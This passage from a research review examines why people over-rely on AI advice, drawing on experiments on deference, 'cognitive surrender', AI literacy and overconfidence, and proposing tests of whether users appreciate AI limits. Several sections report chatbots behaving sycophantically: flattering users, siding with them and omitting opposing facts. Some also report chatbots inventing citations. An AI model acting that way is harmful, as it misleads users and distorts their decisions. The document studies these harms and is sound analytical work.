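In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online, gave everyone feedback and compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. The researchers called both only "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. On the final question, 90% followed GPT-5 when its record was perfect and 55% when it was mixed. For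 human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants deferred to GPT-5 just as readily at the start. When they disagreed with it in the first conversation, 83% adopted its answer before it had any track record, though most of this early advice was true. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it only when something shows them the errors. This would be a problem for much ordinary use, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they do not know, and often nobody tells them whether the answer was right.

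Students who claimed more knowledge of physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who would otherwise admit ignorance still do so when an AI system offers them an answer. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI system.

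The most striking results come from different experiments:

- "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 44% to 3% in the experiment with the largest drop. In the other four, with no money at stake, they fell from between 17% and 36% to between 1% and 6%.
- Correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in the pooled results without money at stake.
- Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

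Since accuracy dropped, some people must have replaced an answer that they knew, or could have worked out, with one from the AI. If they had consulted the AI only when they had no idea, they would have given more wrong answers but kept their right ones.

Unpaid participants with access to the AI seem to have copied nearly all of its answers. In four of the experiments, the AI's advice came from a stored set of 18 answers, two of which were close enough to count as correct under the researchers' marking key. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 11%. In the experiments that used these answers and reported accuracy, these participants scored between 7% and 11%.

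Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong. When an AI system is usually right, following it is sensible, so researchers cannot tell whether a person who stops thinking for herself has made a mistake or sensibly saved effort. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that when the model is usually wrong, people who stop answering "I don't know" cannot be sensibly relying on a reliable tool.

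This is true of the outcome, but the participants didn't know that the model was unreliable. The researchers never showed them its name and did not report telling them which answers were wrong. Many probably knew that chatbots can answer film trivia. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. A participant could reasonably, but wrongly, have assumed that this AI was about as good. The experiments show how readily people defer to an AI system of unknown quality, but not how readily they defer to one they doubt.

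### What money changed

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The table shows the average outcomes per 100 questions in the third study, which reminded people of the rule with each question. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

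| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27.8 | 31.7 | 40.5 |
| No AI, payment | 26.9 | 40.7 | 32.4 |
| AI, no payment | 10.5 | 1.7 | 87.8 |
| AI, payment | 16.0 | 7.8 | 76.2 |

Payment made people with AI a little more careful. They asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But they still answered 92% of the questions and got most of them wrong. Over the six questions, a paid participant with AI lost about 36 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

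Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Payment raised the rate of declining by roughly similar amounts with and without AI. In the earlier experiment that mentioned the payment rule only at the start, payment had no significant effect on declining. The reminders added later may explain the difference, but the researchers stopped asking for confidence ratings at the same time, and those ratings might have encouraged guessing.

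In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries now do in search engines. Without payment, the rate at which people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

The researchers did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, so those who rejected it may have looked up the answer or trusted their memory. They also did not report asking participants what they thought of the AI.

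### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this kind of deference "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where a person delegates one task but stays in charge of the reasoning.

In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with working without AI, participants' accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised their confidence,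 even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

Because each person got both right and wrong advice, the experiment shows that people did not tell the two apart well. It doesn't directly show how closely they checked the advice, so some of the 40-point gap may come from people who checked it but missed the flaw, rather than from surrender.

The third experiment combined cash rewards for each correct answer with feedback after each puzzle, both meant to make people think harder. Shaw and Nave report that they may have partly reduced surrender, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. Because the experiment didn't test the rewards and feedback separately, it can't show which one helped.

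Feedback appears to have had a stronger effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments than in Shaw and Nave's, perhaps because people could learn more from it. Jones and colleagues' assistant had a consistent record in two of the three groups, so its past errors were a useful guide to its next answer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was closer to everyday chatbots, was sometimes right and sometimes wrong for the same person. People who learned that it had failed on one puzzle had reason to be careful, but they still couldn't tell whether to reject its answer to the next.

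Many people rely on AI systems they rate poorly, but people's attitudes still predicted some of their behaviour. Participants who trusted AI more surrendered more, as did those who enjoyed effortful thinking less and those who scored lower on a test of reasoning ability.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

Knowledge of AI may not protect people even from misjudging their own results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found a weak tendency for people who knew more about AI to judge their own results less accurately. They had 246 Americans answer 20 LSAT logic questions and required them to consult GPT-4o at least once per question.

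| | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, from an earlier study | 9.5 |
| Participants with GPT-4o | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 13.7 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score with GPT-4o | 16.5 |
| Participants' estimate of GPT-4o's score alone | 17.7 |

ChatGPT helped, but participants overestimated their scores by about 3.5 questions. One possible reason, shown in the last row, is that they thought ChatGPT alone would have got almost 18 questions right, when it actually got fewer than 14. If they mostly accepted its answers, overestimating ChatGPT would be enough to make them overestimate themselves. People can misjudge how often ChatGPT fails on a particular task even if they fully agree that it makes mistakes.

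Participants also had trouble telling which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, choosing the one a participant was more confident in would identify the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy after the task with a three-part, 31-item questionnaire. Scores for technical understanding had a correlation of 0.21 with overestimation and accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The correlation was 0.10 for critical appraisal, the part closest to knowing an AI system's limits, and 0.05 for practical application. Neither of these two correlations was statistically significant.

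The questionnaire asks people to rate their own abilities but does not test them. Someone who tends to rate herself highly will probably claim both to understand AI and to have scored well on the logic questions, even if her knowledge of AI does not affect how she judges her score. Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, accurately says that these users "considered themselves" more AI literate. But it also quotes the senior researcher, Robin Welsch, as saying that higher AI literacy "brings" more overconfidence, and a small correlation between two self-assessments cannot support that causal claim.

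A second experiment with 452 people paid participants for judging their scores accurately and found the same overall pattern. According to Aalto University, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often just copied the question in and accepted the result. This suggests that they relied heavily on ChatGPT and did little checking, though someone who prompts only once may still check the answer by thinking it through.

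### Who measured knowledge and who measured reliance

The warning experiments did not establish whether participants understood the limits of the system they relied on. These studies don't either, because they measured other things.

| Study | What participants reported | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Ratings of the assistant, after the last decision | Whether they switched to its answer |
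| Shaw and Nave | Trust in AI | Whether they consulted the chatbot, and how its errors affected their accuracy |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated AI literacy, and estimates of ChatGPT's score | Their scores and confidence |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Confidence in their own answers, in one experiment | Whether they asked for advice, answered or declined |

Only Fernandes and colleagues measured anything like stated knowledge, and they relied on self-assessment. Jones and colleagues, like Shaw and Nave, measured opinions of AI, but someone can have a low opinion of AI without being able to name a specific weakness. Marcoccia and colleagues measured neither stated knowledge nor opinions.

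*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on reliance on AI advisors, came closer because it measured both claimed knowledge and reliance in the same people. It asked all 121 participants how familiar they were with the "limitations and shortcomings of generative AI". But it combined their answers with others, such as how often they used ChatGPT, into a single literacy score, and nobody had to describe a limitation.

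Researchers in this field usually rely on self-assessment. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) counts 13 self-report scales and only three that test performance. The two kinds do not measure the same thing, and the subtitle of *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) refers to a "misalignment" between them. None of the reliance studies asked participants to explain an AI system's limits in their own words, as a consent assessor would, before observing how they used it.

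## Whether overreliance by informed users is a failure of appreciation

Asking users to explain a limit beforehand would show who knows it, but not why someone who knows it goes on to accept a false answer. It is tempting to conclude that she didn't think the limit applied to her. The argument would be:

1. The user can state the limit.
2. She accepts an answer to which the limit applies.
3. Nothing else explains why she accepts it.
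4. Therefore she does not believe that the limit applies here.

Consent assessors have reason to distrust this argument because it depends on inferring a belief from a decision. Candura and Northern made the same decision but had very different beliefs about the danger.

### Whether she knows the limit, and whether it applies

Researchers have seldom tested the first premise. The experiments on warnings mostly checked whether participants were paying attention, and people can overrate what they know. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), an interview study in China, participants who were pressed to explain how AI works could offer only remarks such as "it can chat". But many of them had received made-up information from a chatbot. A person can know that chatbots make things up without knowing why.

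The premise is much safer for some participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), who used chatbots for emotional support. They called sycophancy "glazing", and many had given their chatbot standing instructions not to do it.

The second premise is ambiguous. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" means that any answer might be wrong, but only some answers are. The user in the earlier example accepted 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones. If she accepted all 84 without a thought, she had the same attitude to each, so the 12 wrong ones are no better evidence of what she believed than the 72 right ones. Her rate of overreliance therefore can't measure her appreciation. It matters more whether she treated an answer as possibly wrong, and she could have done that, checked it carefully and still missed the mistake.

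It can also be hard to say whether someone has accepted an answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A person may keep talking to a chatbot that always takes her side without believing what it tells her.

### Other explanations for an unchecked answer

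The third premise is the weakest, because at least six other explanations are plausible. Each predicts something that a researcher could look for.

| Explanation | What would point to it rather than to failed appreciation |
|---|---|
| Reasoned choice | She gives a realistic chance that this answer is wrong, and checks when more is at stake |
| Time pressure | She says the answer may be wrong, and checks it if she gets more time |
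| Inability to spot the error | She can't find the mistake even after a researcher tells her there is one |
| Forgetting | A bare reminder of the limit is enough to make her check |
| Persuasion despite doubt | She says that this chatbot is flattering her, and her opinion still moves |
| Lack of alternatives | She names the risk to herself, and switches once she has an acceptable alternative |

These explanations can overlap with failed appreciation. A hurried user may also believe that the limit doesn't apply to her, so evidence that she was in a hurry doesn't show what she believes.

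### When it makes sense not to check

Checking costs time or money, and most answers from a good AI system are right. A simple rule is to check when:

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss from the error) > cost of checking

The left-hand side is the expected gain from checking. If a check costs $5 and finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs $500, then when 2% of answers like this one are wrong, the expected gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8. The user should check, because $8 is more than the $5 cost. If only 1% are wrong, the expected gain is $4 and she should not. The break-even error rate is 1.25%.

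| Situation | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Loss | Cost of checking | Expected gain | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2% | 80% | $500 | $5 | $8 | Yes |
| Better model | 1% | 80% | $500 | $5 | $4 | No |
| Less effective check | 2% | 40% | $500 | $5 | $4 | No |
| Close to a deadline | 2% | 80% | $500 | $10 | $8 | No |
| Better model, more at stake | 1% | 80% | $5,000 | $5 | $40 | Yes |

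A user who follows this rule will still accept some wrong answers. Over 300 answers from the better model in the second row, she would accept about three wrong ones and lose $1,500. Checking all 300 would cost $1,500 and still miss a fifth of the errors, which would bring the total to $1,800. She would be right not to check, but her measured overreliance would be 100% because she accepted every wrong answer.

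In the rule, appreciation affects the chance of error a user assigns to an answer. A user who appreciates the limit assigns a realistic chance to the answer in front of her. One who doesn't may agree that 1% of answers are wrong but treat this one as certain to be right. Neither checks the answer when $500 is at stake, so leaving it unchecked doesn't show whether a user appreciates the limit. They should behave differently when $5,000 is at stake, because only the first has a reason to start checking.

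A user can also apply the wrong figure to herself in good faith. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment overestimated ChatGPT's score on the logic questions. A user who shared their belief would put the chance of error at 11.5% instead of 31.5%, and might skip a check that was worth making. This resembles therapeutic misestimation, because she has the odds wrong but doesn't consider herself an exception to them.

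As models improve, errors become less likely, and it becomes reasonable to leave more answers unchecked. If the remaining errors are also harder to find, checking becomes even less worthwhile. But people may trust better models with more important work, where an error could do more harm. A habit of checking everything, or nothing, can therefore be sensible with one model and task but not with another.

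Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance in which people weigh how likely the system is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves and what is at stake. Few people consciously do this calculation before accepting an answer, but such models can still predict their behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues also call overreliance typically unintentional. This is compatible with a reasoned choice, since a user who decides not to check an answer can knowingly risk an error without intending to accept one.

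It is hard to believe that the Alabama lawyer made a reasoned choice not to check his citations. Suppose looking up a case took $20 of his time and always exposed a fake. Given the $17,200 he had to pay the other side, checking would have been worthwhile if more than one citation in 860 was invented. Even if a single fake had cost him only a tenth of that sum, the threshold would be one in 86. His opponents had just caught several fakes in his first brief, so he could hardly expect nobody to check the second.

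The rule counts only losses that the user cares about. Someone who knows that an error would harm a client or a stranger might fully appreciate the risk and still skip the check, in which case the fault would be indifference to other people.

### Hurry, missed errors and forgetting

The rule already covers some time pressure, since a deadline makes each minute of checking a greater sacrifice. A user who weighs the deadline against the risk is making a reasoned choice. But hurry can also stop her from considering the risk at all. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may fall back on a model's output when a task demands more than they can process. This argument is plausible but theoretical, and they don't report an experiment that varied the time available to users who knew the limit.

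The evidence that users over-rely on AI because they can't spot its errors is stronger for some kinds of error than for others. This inability can't explain much of the overreliance in the third tissue experiment, where people working without the AI rarely got the same samples wrong.

One-sided advice is much harder to detect, because every sentence in it may be true. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analysed 10,019 conversations and found that the chatbot was more likely to raise considerations that supported the way the participant was already leaning. A user who checked each point might find nothing wrong, since the problem was what the chatbot had left out.

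*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. According to a summary in *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, this user can end up with false beliefs even if she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and receives only true information. If so, a person can be misled without any failure of appreciation. The model can't show how often this happens to real people, who don't update their beliefs perfectly.

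A user who can't spot an error in a medical answer may still believe that the answer could be wrong and know that she can't judge it. She can then ask a pharmacist or wait before acting. If she has the chance to do either but does neither, something other than her inability to spot the error must explain why she went ahead.

A patient usually decides once, soon after someone has told her the facts, whereas a chatbot user may make dozens of small decisions a day, months after she last thought about the system's limits. By then she may have forgotten that its answers can be wrong. If an interviewer asked whether the last answer might be wrong, she might immediately say "of course", because the question would remind her. In a consent-style interview, the interviewer would then conclude that she appreciates this limit and miss that she forgets it in everyday use.

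The sycophancy banners had only a weak effect even though they stayed on the screen throughout, which is hard to explain by forgetting. Unless participants had stopped noticing the banners, they were swayed for some other reason.

### Flattery that works on people who see through it

Knowing that someone is flattering you may not stop the flattery from working. In 2010 Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published experiments on insincere compliments in advertising. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants judged a new department store from an advertisement that praised their sense of style. The great majority recognised that the store was flattering them to sell clothes.

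The researchers compared participants' immediate reactions to the store, which they called implicit attitudes, with their more considered opinions. The immediate reactions were more favourable and better predicted how likely participants said they were to shop there or join the store's club. In one of the studies, which HKUST describes, 55 students read a flattering leaflet from a fictional store, and the researchers asked about their attitudes and purchasing intentions again three days later. According to the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, people kept their favourable first reaction even as they discounted the compliments.

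Chan and Sengupta suspected that flattery works because people want to feel good about themselves. They had some participants write about a trait they would like to change and others about a trait they valued. Flattery affected the first group's implicit attitudes more than the second's. If flattery from chatbots works the same way, someone who doubts herself just after quarrelling with a friend would be especially susceptible to it.

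The experiments are only indirect evidence about AI. Liking a shop is very different from deciding that you were right in a quarrel, and the participants reported what they would buy, not what they bought. The experiments also used a leaflet, which, unlike an AI system, can't respond to what its reader tells it.

It's also uncertain how much of a sycophantic chatbot's influence comes from flattery. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues. The third, with 1,183 participants, separated the chatbot's one-sided facts from its praise. The facts were mainly responsible for making people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds for other topics, many users are swayed because they don't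 see the facts the chatbot leaves out, and the research on insincere flattery applies to fewer users.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found less influence of either kind. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from objective to extremely sycophantic. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. But only about 50 people used each version, and even the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test. The objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to reduce people's confidence in their opinions, and people found it less respectful and less satisfying.

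A user can also appreciate only part of the risk. Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford linguist who has studied chatbots that side with people in their disputes, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them but don't know that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Someone might believe that her chatbot flatters her but be sure that the flattery doesn't affect her judgement. She differs from a user who knows she is susceptible and is swayed anyway.

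### Worried users with few alternatives

Vecchione and colleagues studied 18 adults in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over six months, the researchers interviewed all of them, and smaller groups kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a final interview.

Most participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into talking about their feelings. Several could not get or afford therapy. One could not pay $200 and found even an online therapy service's reduced rate too expensive. Others had lost their insurance or faced months-long waits. Some had friends but didn't want to burden them, and one felt judged by people but not by a chatbot.

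Participants worried about dependence, privacy and the chatbot's constant agreement. One said that whatever she told the chatbot, it would say she was right, and that she needed "to not get caught up in that". Participants asked for pushback or both sides of an issue, or set limits on their sessions. Yet some went back for reassurance they knew was sycophantic. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that such users have a "deficit of options" rather than a lack of information, and that disclosure requirements cannot fix this deficit.

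The sample was small, and the people who volunteered may have been unusually reflective. The researchers also acknowledge that they started from the view that existing AI governance is inadequate. These limitations matter little for the third premise, because a few genuine cases are enough to show that people can know a limit, believe it applies to them and carry on. But because of these limitations, the study can't show how common such people are.

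A lack of alternatives doesn't explain every participant's behaviour. The person who felt judged by other people had somebody to talk to but preferred the chatbot, which is closer to a reasoned choice. One participant's remark could suggest failed appreciation. She said she could easily have been "sucked into some of that" if she hadn't been "in a better spot", as if the danger were mainly to people worse off than herself. But she also said that a chatbot's continual questions had made her "spiral worse", so she evidently didn't think she was immune.

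*What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025), an early account of the same project, notes that participants' knowledge of the risks and their concern about them varied separately. Some were well informed about privacy but not especially bothered. Others cared but felt powerless; one said, "There's nothing I can do about it." The first group may value privacy less than the researchers do, and the second may see the danger to themselves clearly. Continued use does not show that people in either group think the risk applies only to others.

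### Evidence that people exempt themselves

The best argument for failed appreciation comes from media research on the third-person effect, in which people accept that a message or bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this effect as one reason their sycophancy banners did so little, though they did not test it. They also cite research on preventive health, in which people act on a risk only when they feel personally susceptible to it.

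Other studies show that people often miss sycophancy directed at them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford University. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased.

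Some people attribute a chatbot's behaviour or errors to their own prompts. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. In later interviews, many who had noticed a difference put it down to how they had prompted. One observed that the less sycophantic chatbot warned of mistakes while the other just validated ideas, but added that "it could have been the way I prompted". Many of the Chinese teenagers also blamed wrong answers on how they had asked the question, and tried to improve their prompts. A person who believes that errors come from bad prompts can accept that chatbots make mistakes and still think her own careful question has prevented them. She would be partly right, because prompts do affect answers, so she fails to appreciate the limit only if she trusts her prompts far more than the evidence justifies.

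Outsiders seem to notice sycophancy more easily than users do. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated conversations they had not taken part in, and gave higher scores to chatbots that the researchers had prompted to be highly sycophantic. But the people in the other studies judged different conversations, in which the sycophancy may sometimes have been less blatant. To show that users fail to notice flattery aimed at them, researchers would need to have users and outsiders rate the same conversations.

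Some evidence also suggests that users do notice sycophancy. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), at least half of the participants rated their own chatbot's sycophancy at 5 or more on a nine-point scale. The paper counts them as reporting sycophantic tendencies, but 5 was the neutral point, and the average ratings were slightly below it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) gives clearer examples from ChatGPT users' comments. Some users checked its praise against what they knew of their own writing's quality, or compared its answers with books and other AI systems. One posed as a different person to see whether the answer would change. These users plainly thought the limit applied to them, though people who comment on sycophancy are more likely than most to have looked for it.

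A user can fail to notice flattery without believing she is exempt from it. According to Stanford University, the chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to put their support in neutral, academic language. The sycophantic ones were also less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or that person's point of view. A user could suspect flattery, reread the conversation and find none. To tell whether she thinks she is exempt, a researcher would have to ask her how likely the chatbot was to flatter other people with similar problems and how likely it was to be flattering her. If she gave a lower figure for herself without a good reason, that would be evidence of failed appreciation.

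### Which cases the concept fits

A consent assessor would judge whether a patient lacked appreciation by asking what the patient believed and why, without first trying to rule out every other explanation. This approach also works better for AI users than the argument by elimination. A user fails to appreciate a limit when she can state it but gives a poor reason for thinking that it doesn't affect the answer she has accepted. For example, a lawyer may trust a citation because it has a volume and page number, or a novice may think that good prompting has stopped a chatbot from flattering him. Both lack appreciation in the wider sense, which doesn't imply that they lack the capacity to make decisions.

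"Failure of appreciation" does not describe a user who skips a check that isn't worth doing, who keeps confiding in a chatbot she distrusts because she can't afford a therapist, or who knows she is easily flattered and is swayed anyway. These users already believe that the limit applies to them, so convincing them of it would not change what they do. Forgetting is a borderline case, because the user believes in the limit whenever she thinks of it, but that belief doesn't protect her when she forgets.

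Lawyers who repeated the mistake are still hard to classify. The second mistake was too risky to be a sensible gamble, and they could have looked up the cases. But the Alabama lawyer may have thought his new citations were safe, or he may have been in a hurry and not thought about them at all. Neither his brief nor the court's decision shows which.

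## How appreciation of AI limits could be measured

To find out whether the Alabama lawyer believed his new citations were safe, somebody would have had to ask him before he filed the brief, and then see whether he looked them up. No published instrument appears to combine questions about what users believe with observation of what they then do. Researchers could build one from methods already tested separately, but nobody has shown that the combination works.

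### Looking for an existing test

*Beyond AI Literacy*, a review by Daniele Verí, covers 24 publications on measures of competent AI use. These include knowledge tests, self-rating scales, and measures of verification, reliance, trust and dependency. As Verí describes them, none tests whether a user can restate a disclosed weakness and then say whether it affects an answer she just received. Verí updated an earlier review and did not search exhaustively, so such a measure may exist.

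The closest existing measure is probably the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which has 13 self-report items. In studies with 1,341 people, its developers found that those with higher scores checked in more varied ways and were better at judging claims in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based system. But the scale measures a general habit of checking, so a user can score well without connecting any particular limit with the answer on her screen. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) presents a similar 20-item scale for students.

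*TherapyProbe* (2026) borrows the clinical term "therapeutic misconception" to describe people who overestimate the care a chatbot can give, but it studies the chatbots through simulated conversations rather than using the clinical method.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring appreciation of AI limits. They design tests for employers in which candidates work with a live AI system, because knowing that models hallucinate doesn't mean a person will catch a hallucination in their own work. But these tests measure skill, and someone can appreciate a limit and still be bad at catching errors.

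### Questions about invented citations

An interview could borrow its structure from the MacCAT-CR. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a subject she is working on and gets an answer with ten references. The interviewer tells her that one in ten of this chatbot's references on such subjects is invented, then asks her the questions in the table. A rater scores each answer from 0 to 2.

| Question | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
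|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: What can go wrong with this chatbot's references? | "It can cite an article that doesn't exist." | "They can be wrong." | "Some of them cost money to read." |
| Appreciation: How likely is it that the chatbot made up the third reference in your answer? Why? | "About one in ten. I can't tell by looking at it." | "There's a chance, I suppose, but it looks fine." | "It's real. It has a volume and a page number." |
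| Appreciation: What will you do before you use it, and why? | "Find the article and read the part I'm citing." | "Double-check it somehow." | "Ask the chatbot if it's sure." |
| Appreciation: What would happen to you if it turned out to be invented? | "My supervisor would stop trusting the rest of my work." | "It wouldn't be great." | "That wouldn't happen to me." |

The interviewer scores understanding out of 2 and appreciation out of 6, and keeps the two totals separate. If a user scores less than 2 for understanding, the interviewer should explain the limit again and repeat the question before going on.

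Raters should mark users' reasons rather than their decisions about whether to check a reference, because marking the decision would repeat the mistake of inferring a belief from a choice. "I won't check it, because I'm only curious and won't be citing anything" deserves 2 marks, since the user accepts that the reference may be false and sees that little depends on it. "I know it's real, because I've read it" also deserves 2 marks.

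The question about likelihood is about a single reference because the probability for a whole list is hard to calculate. If the chatbot invents each reference with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is invented is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A user who answers "10%" for the whole list may accept that the limit applies to her but have made a mistake about probability.

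The disclosed rate must also be true of the system she is using. The newest models almost never invent references, so a user of one would be right to answer "almost certainly real." The interviewer would then do better to ask about a weakness the model still has, such as citing a real article for a claim that isn't in it.

Two more questions could show whether the user makes an exception of herself:

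- Of 100 references that this chatbot gives other people with similar questions, how many would you expect it to have made up?
- Of 100 references that it gives you, how many would you expect it to have made up?

If she answers 10 for other people and 2 for herself, the gap is 8. This shouldn't automatically earn or lose marks, because she may have a good reason, such as asking only about well-documented subjects, and the interviewer has to find out whether she does. In a large random sample of a chatbot's users, the average answers for "you" and for other people should be about equal, because each user's chats count as other people's chats for everyone else. If the average for "you" is clearly lower, some of these users must be wrong, though nobody can tell which ones.

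A written short form would be cheaper than an interview, but it should keep the open questions. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice tests can overestimate understanding, because people may guess an answer or recognise one they could not have produced. Negatively worded statements are also a problem. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 15 of the 121 participants agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security issues when using AI, an odd result that the researchers consider typical of such wording.

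### Why asking isn't enough

Surveys suggest that people already know the right answers to questions about AI's limits. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found high awareness of AI mistakes, and many respondents said they checked the output.

However, people's reports of their own checking may be unreliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, while 42% said they copied ready-formatted references without checking them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because some respondents may have copied the references from a source other than AI. But *GhostCite*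 (2026), which also includes a survey on citation habits, warns that respondents may exaggerate their diligence because it makes them look good.

When users answer the question "What will you do before you use it?", they are predicting their own behavior, and even honest users may predict badly. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people expected AI to save them an average of 56 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved less than 8. Researchers can use the interview to record what a user believes and intends, but they have to watch her work to learn whether she acts on it.

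### A behavioural test with planted errors

The test would use a research chatbot with two modes. In ordinary mode, the chatbot writes its own references, so it may invent some. In catalogue mode, the system copies references from a library catalogue, so it can't invent any. The researchers would explain this once, and a small label would show which mode is on.

Each user then completes 20 short tasks, ten in each mode and in mixed order, with one reference per task. A button beside each reference opens the library's record of it, and the researchers count a task as checked if the user presses the button. They put an invented reference in one in ten ordinary-mode tasks, the rate they disclosed. They give no feedback until the end, because a user who saw which references were false could learn to check ordinary mode without applying the disclosure.

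The score is:

(percentage checked where the limit applies) − (percentage checked where it does not)

Suppose three users all have full marks for understanding.

| User | Checked in ordinary mode | Checked in catalogue mode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Ben | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Carla | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The interview question about understanding can't distinguish these users, but their behaviour differs greatly. Ben does most of his checking where an invented reference is possible. Ana checks little, and the disclosure doesn't change where she checks. Carla checks the most, but she checks just as often where the error cannot occur as where it can, so a simple count would misleadingly make her look like the most careful user.

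General distrust raises both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect. If a warning made Ben check another 10% of the tasks in each mode, his rates would be 80% and 30%, and his score would still be 50. The score would rise only if the warning increased his checking more where the limit applies than where it doesn't.

All ten ordinary-mode tasks count towards the score, including those with real references, because appreciating the limit means treating each reference as possibly false. The planted references are there to make the disclosure true and to show whether users who press the button notice the problem, and whether users who don't press it go on to use the false reference.

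A score of zero is ambiguous, as Ana and Carla show, and it may be common. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong on three of six factual questions, and a browser extension recorded which other pages they opened. 82 people consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to consult one when the chatbot was wrong.

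If people were this uniform in the proposed test, almost three-quarters of them would score zero. They might vary more, because any of Yazan and colleagues' questions could have had a wrong answer, so nobody had a clear reason to check some and not others. The test should still report both rates alongside the score. For Carla, the interview could show whether she believes the limit applies and checks everything out of habit, or has never taken in what catalogue mode does.

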